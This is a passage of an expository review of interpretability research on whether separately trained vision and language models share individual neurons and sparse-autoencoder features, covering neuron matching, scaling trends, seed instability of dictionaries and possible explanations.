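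Linear maps did only slightly better than rotations, so the layers had nearly the same shape. One-to-one pairings of neurons scored lower but still well above chance. To test whether individual neurons mattered, the researchers randomly rotated one network's activations and paired the neurons again. The table shows the lowest and highest pairing scores across layers for the ImageNet networks.

| Network | Original neurons | After a random rotation |
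|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

The rotation lowered the scores, which shows that the networks share some individual neurons. But the scores were still high after rotation, even though the rotated coordinates are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, so a pairing score of 0.5 is not by itself evidence of shared neurons. The drop caused by the rotation is more informative than the score itself.

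Kapoor and colleagues also tested two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet from different seeds with MoCo, a contrastive method. A random rotation lowered the average pairing score by about 15 percent, so contrastive training also leads to some shared neurons.

In vision transformers, the rotation made no difference. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks converge on shared axes and transformers do not. However, they compared only the transformers' class token, a vector that collects information from the whole image. Probably no nonlinear function acts on each of its coordinates separately, so this test could miss shared neurons elsewhere in the network.

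Since the networks in each pair had the same training data, these results give a baseline for different seeds. They don't show what happens when the data change.

### Rosetta Neurons

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for shared neurons in a more varied group of networks: three image generators and five encoders. The encoders were a supervised ResNet-50, two versions of DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), a masked autoencoder and CLIP. CLIP was the only image-text contrastive model and the only encoder not trained on ImageNet. It was trained on data OpenAI collected from the web.

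The researchers created 1,600 images with a generator and ran them through an encoder. For each unit in both networks, they mapped where in each image it was active. They calculated the correlation between every generator unit and every encoder unit, over all images and positions, and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches. They called the generator units with a match in every encoder Rosetta Neurons.

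After merging near-duplicates, the researchers typically found around 50 shared concepts. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, these included the head, hand, shirt and fish, as well as contours and skin tone. When they searched for a generator input that would reproduce a given photograph, also optimizing for agreement between the matched units made the reconstructions more accurate.

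Fifty units is a small number for networks with thousands. The count is low partly because a unit had to match in all five encoders, so it doesn't measure how much CLIP shares with any one ImageNet model.

### Shared neurons in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the method to much larger models, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models. They compared each vision encoder with an image generator of similar size on 50,000 generated images, and counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's best match. They also compared language models from different developers.

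The number of shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the fraction that are shared falls by 60 percent. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. Scrambling the inputs of one trained model left only about 20 to 100 matches.

The researchers also compared pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in seed:

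| Model size (parameters) | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 17% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5% |

Even with the same data, architecture and objective, about 95 percent of the neurons in the largest pair of models had no mutual best match. Without a baseline like this one, a low share of matched neurons between models trained on different datasets is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the data.

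Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as competition for neurons. If a network has more features than neurons, it can give the most important features a neuron each and must mix the rest. Let the importance of the $r$th feature be proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, and let $s_r$ measure how cleanly one neuron isolates it. The network then maximizes

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N,$$

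where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that gets any, which gives $s_r=(r_0/r)^\beta-1$ up to a cutoff $r_0$. The total then grows like $r_0^\beta$, so the budget allows $r_0$ to grow like $N^{1/\beta}$. Features isolated cleanly enough to match across models grow at the same rate. A power of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.7.

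This account predicts that shared neurons should become more specific as models grow, and measurements support this. For example, one neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, found by matching that model with one from another family, could distinguish JavaScript from code in several other languages almost perfectly.

But the derivation assumes that both networks learned from comparable data and rank the same features in the same order, so it can't predict what happens when a feature is important in one dataset but not in the other. For example, detecting coral species might be useful enough to justify a neuron in an encoder trained on animals and plants, but not in one trained on street scenes.

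The vision comparisons don't fill this gap either, because an OpenCLIP encoder and an image generator differ in objective and architecture as well as training data. A cleaner test would match neurons between two CLIP models that differ only in the web dataset they were trained on and, for comparison, between two that differ only in random seed.

### A dictionary for three models at once

Many features may not have a dedicated neuron, so researchers also look for them as directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that limiting the number of directions used for each input will lead each direction to represent one recognizable concept.

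Two dictionaries trained on different models contain vectors from different spaces, so they can't be compared directly. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a single set of 6,144 concepts on three vision models: SigLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. At each training step, one model chosen at random supplies the activations, and its encoder converts them into a short list of active concepts. Each model's dictionary then has to reconstruct that model's activations from the same list.

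The shared concepts explained some of the variance in every model's activations, even when the list of concepts came from another model. They ranged from colors and thin, wiry objects to dog faces and groups of animals' faces. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three models.

Equal frequency is weak evidence that a concept is shared, because the concept could be active on 1,000 image patches in each model without any patch in common. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a concept was active in all three models on the same patch. Roughly the 100 most important concepts were active in all three models in 50 to 80 percent of the cases in which one model activated them. The averages over a wider set of concepts were lower, at 34 percent for SigLIP, 33 percent for the ImageNet classifier and 27 percent for DINOv2.

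The researchers report that the concepts most often active in all three models at once are also the most important for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 over all concepts. Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured. A concept that is active more often has more chances to be active in all three models at once, and it also contributes more to the average reconstruction.

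Some concepts appeared mainly in one model. Several of DINOv2's responded to converging lines, tilted views and other signs of depth, and some of SigLIP's responded both to an object and to written words for it. SigLIP seems to have learned these from captions, which suggests that the objective and the kind of data affect which features a model learns.

Joint training favors concepts that all the models have, since these reduce the reconstruction error most. To check whether the concepts also appear without joint training, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and looked for matching directions, with a cosine above 0.5. They found matches for 38 percent of the concepts in the ImageNet classifier, 26 percent in DINOv2 and 23 percent in SigLIP, while random directions gave no matches.

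Joint training reportedly finds some concepts that separate training misses. That may be true, but two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model also differ in the concepts they find.

### When two dictionaries of one model disagree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its input weights and output weights both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

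Dictionaries of about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 percent of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries of the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features had clear interpretations, so they were not simply failures. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

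How many features match also depends on the amount of training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples of a language model's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For one kind of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of features matched strictly after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. The dictionaries trained on these smaller samples reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so two dictionaries can perform about equally well while sharing few features.

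### Unstable features in stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly explain the disagreement. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the others, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test was easier because it used only the output directions, and the dictionaries were smaller.

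About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, while 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Removing these unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many because unstable features were active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details, such as punctuation and word fragments.

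The unstable features differed between runs, but together they occupied similar parts of the activation space. The main directions that summarized one run's unstable features also summarized those of other runs well.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run found the plane but described it with a different set.

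It is uncertain how much of the instability in real models has this cause, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. The shared region is also large, so runs could agree on it and still differ in much of the detail. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features spread over 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones.

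### Telling the tool's errors from the models' differences

A mismatch between two models' dictionaries may come from the sparse autoencoders rather than the models. Suppose two dictionaries of model A share 42 percent of their features, and a dictionary of model B shares 40 percent with one of them. The models could still have exactly the same features, because two dictionaries of the same model overlap hardly any more than that. This makes the 23 to 38 percent overlap that Thasarathan and colleagues found hard to interpret, since their baseline was random directions and not a second dictionary of the same model.

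Researchers could train several dictionaries on each model and test whether features that are stable across one model's dictionaries also appear in the other model's. They could also compare the subspaces that groups of features span, so that two models could still match if they divide the same plane into different features. If a rotation between the models is known, they could train a dictionary on only one model, rotate it, and test whether it reconstructs the other model's activations.

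Sparse autoencoders can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that a public collection of them for the Gemma 2 models used the same seed throughout, and they suspect that the shared seed explains why another group could match features so well between neighboring layers. Convincing labels don't rule out such errors, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from an untrained GPT-2 could get high interpretability scores even though few of them reappeared across seeds.

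### Why separate models might share features

Architecture probably explains part of the agreement, especially in early layers. In Kapoor and colleagues' networks, the earliest layers matched well under a rotation before training, and training barely changed the match. But an untrained network's individual neurons rarely match another's, as the Pythia counts show, so architecture alone doesn't account for shared neurons.

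In the convolutional networks, nearly all the agreement under a rotation appeared within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the agreement more to architecture and the statistics of the images than to solving the final task, but caution that their measures may miss later changes. Both networks in each pair were trained on the same images, so the experiment can't show whether the agreement depends on properties of photographs in general or of that particular collection.

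Models can share some features without sharing a training objective, since Rosetta Neurons link classifiers, generators and CLIP. A shared objective may still have an effect. Dravid and colleagues found clear growth in shared neurons in every vision family except DINOv3. They suspect that DINOv3 differs because of an added training constraint that keeps parts of its internal representations close to their earlier state.

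*Rosetta Neurons* favors a simpler explanation, that the concepts recur because they are part of the visual world. CLIP's matches with ImageNet models support this, because CLIP was trained on images from a different source. But most of the other models in that comparison were trained on ImageNet, and the universal sparse autoencoder learned its concepts from ImageNet photographs, regardless of what the three models had been trained on. Features that matter only for other kinds of images therefore had little chance to appear.

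Separate collections of photographs also have much in common because people tend to hold the camera level, put the subject near the middle and photograph some things, such as dogs, more often than others. A neuron for a centered object could therefore recur in encoders trained on two web crawls that share no images. Encoders trained on images that no photographer frames, such as those from street-mapping cars or wildlife cameras, would help to test whether these habits explain the shared features.
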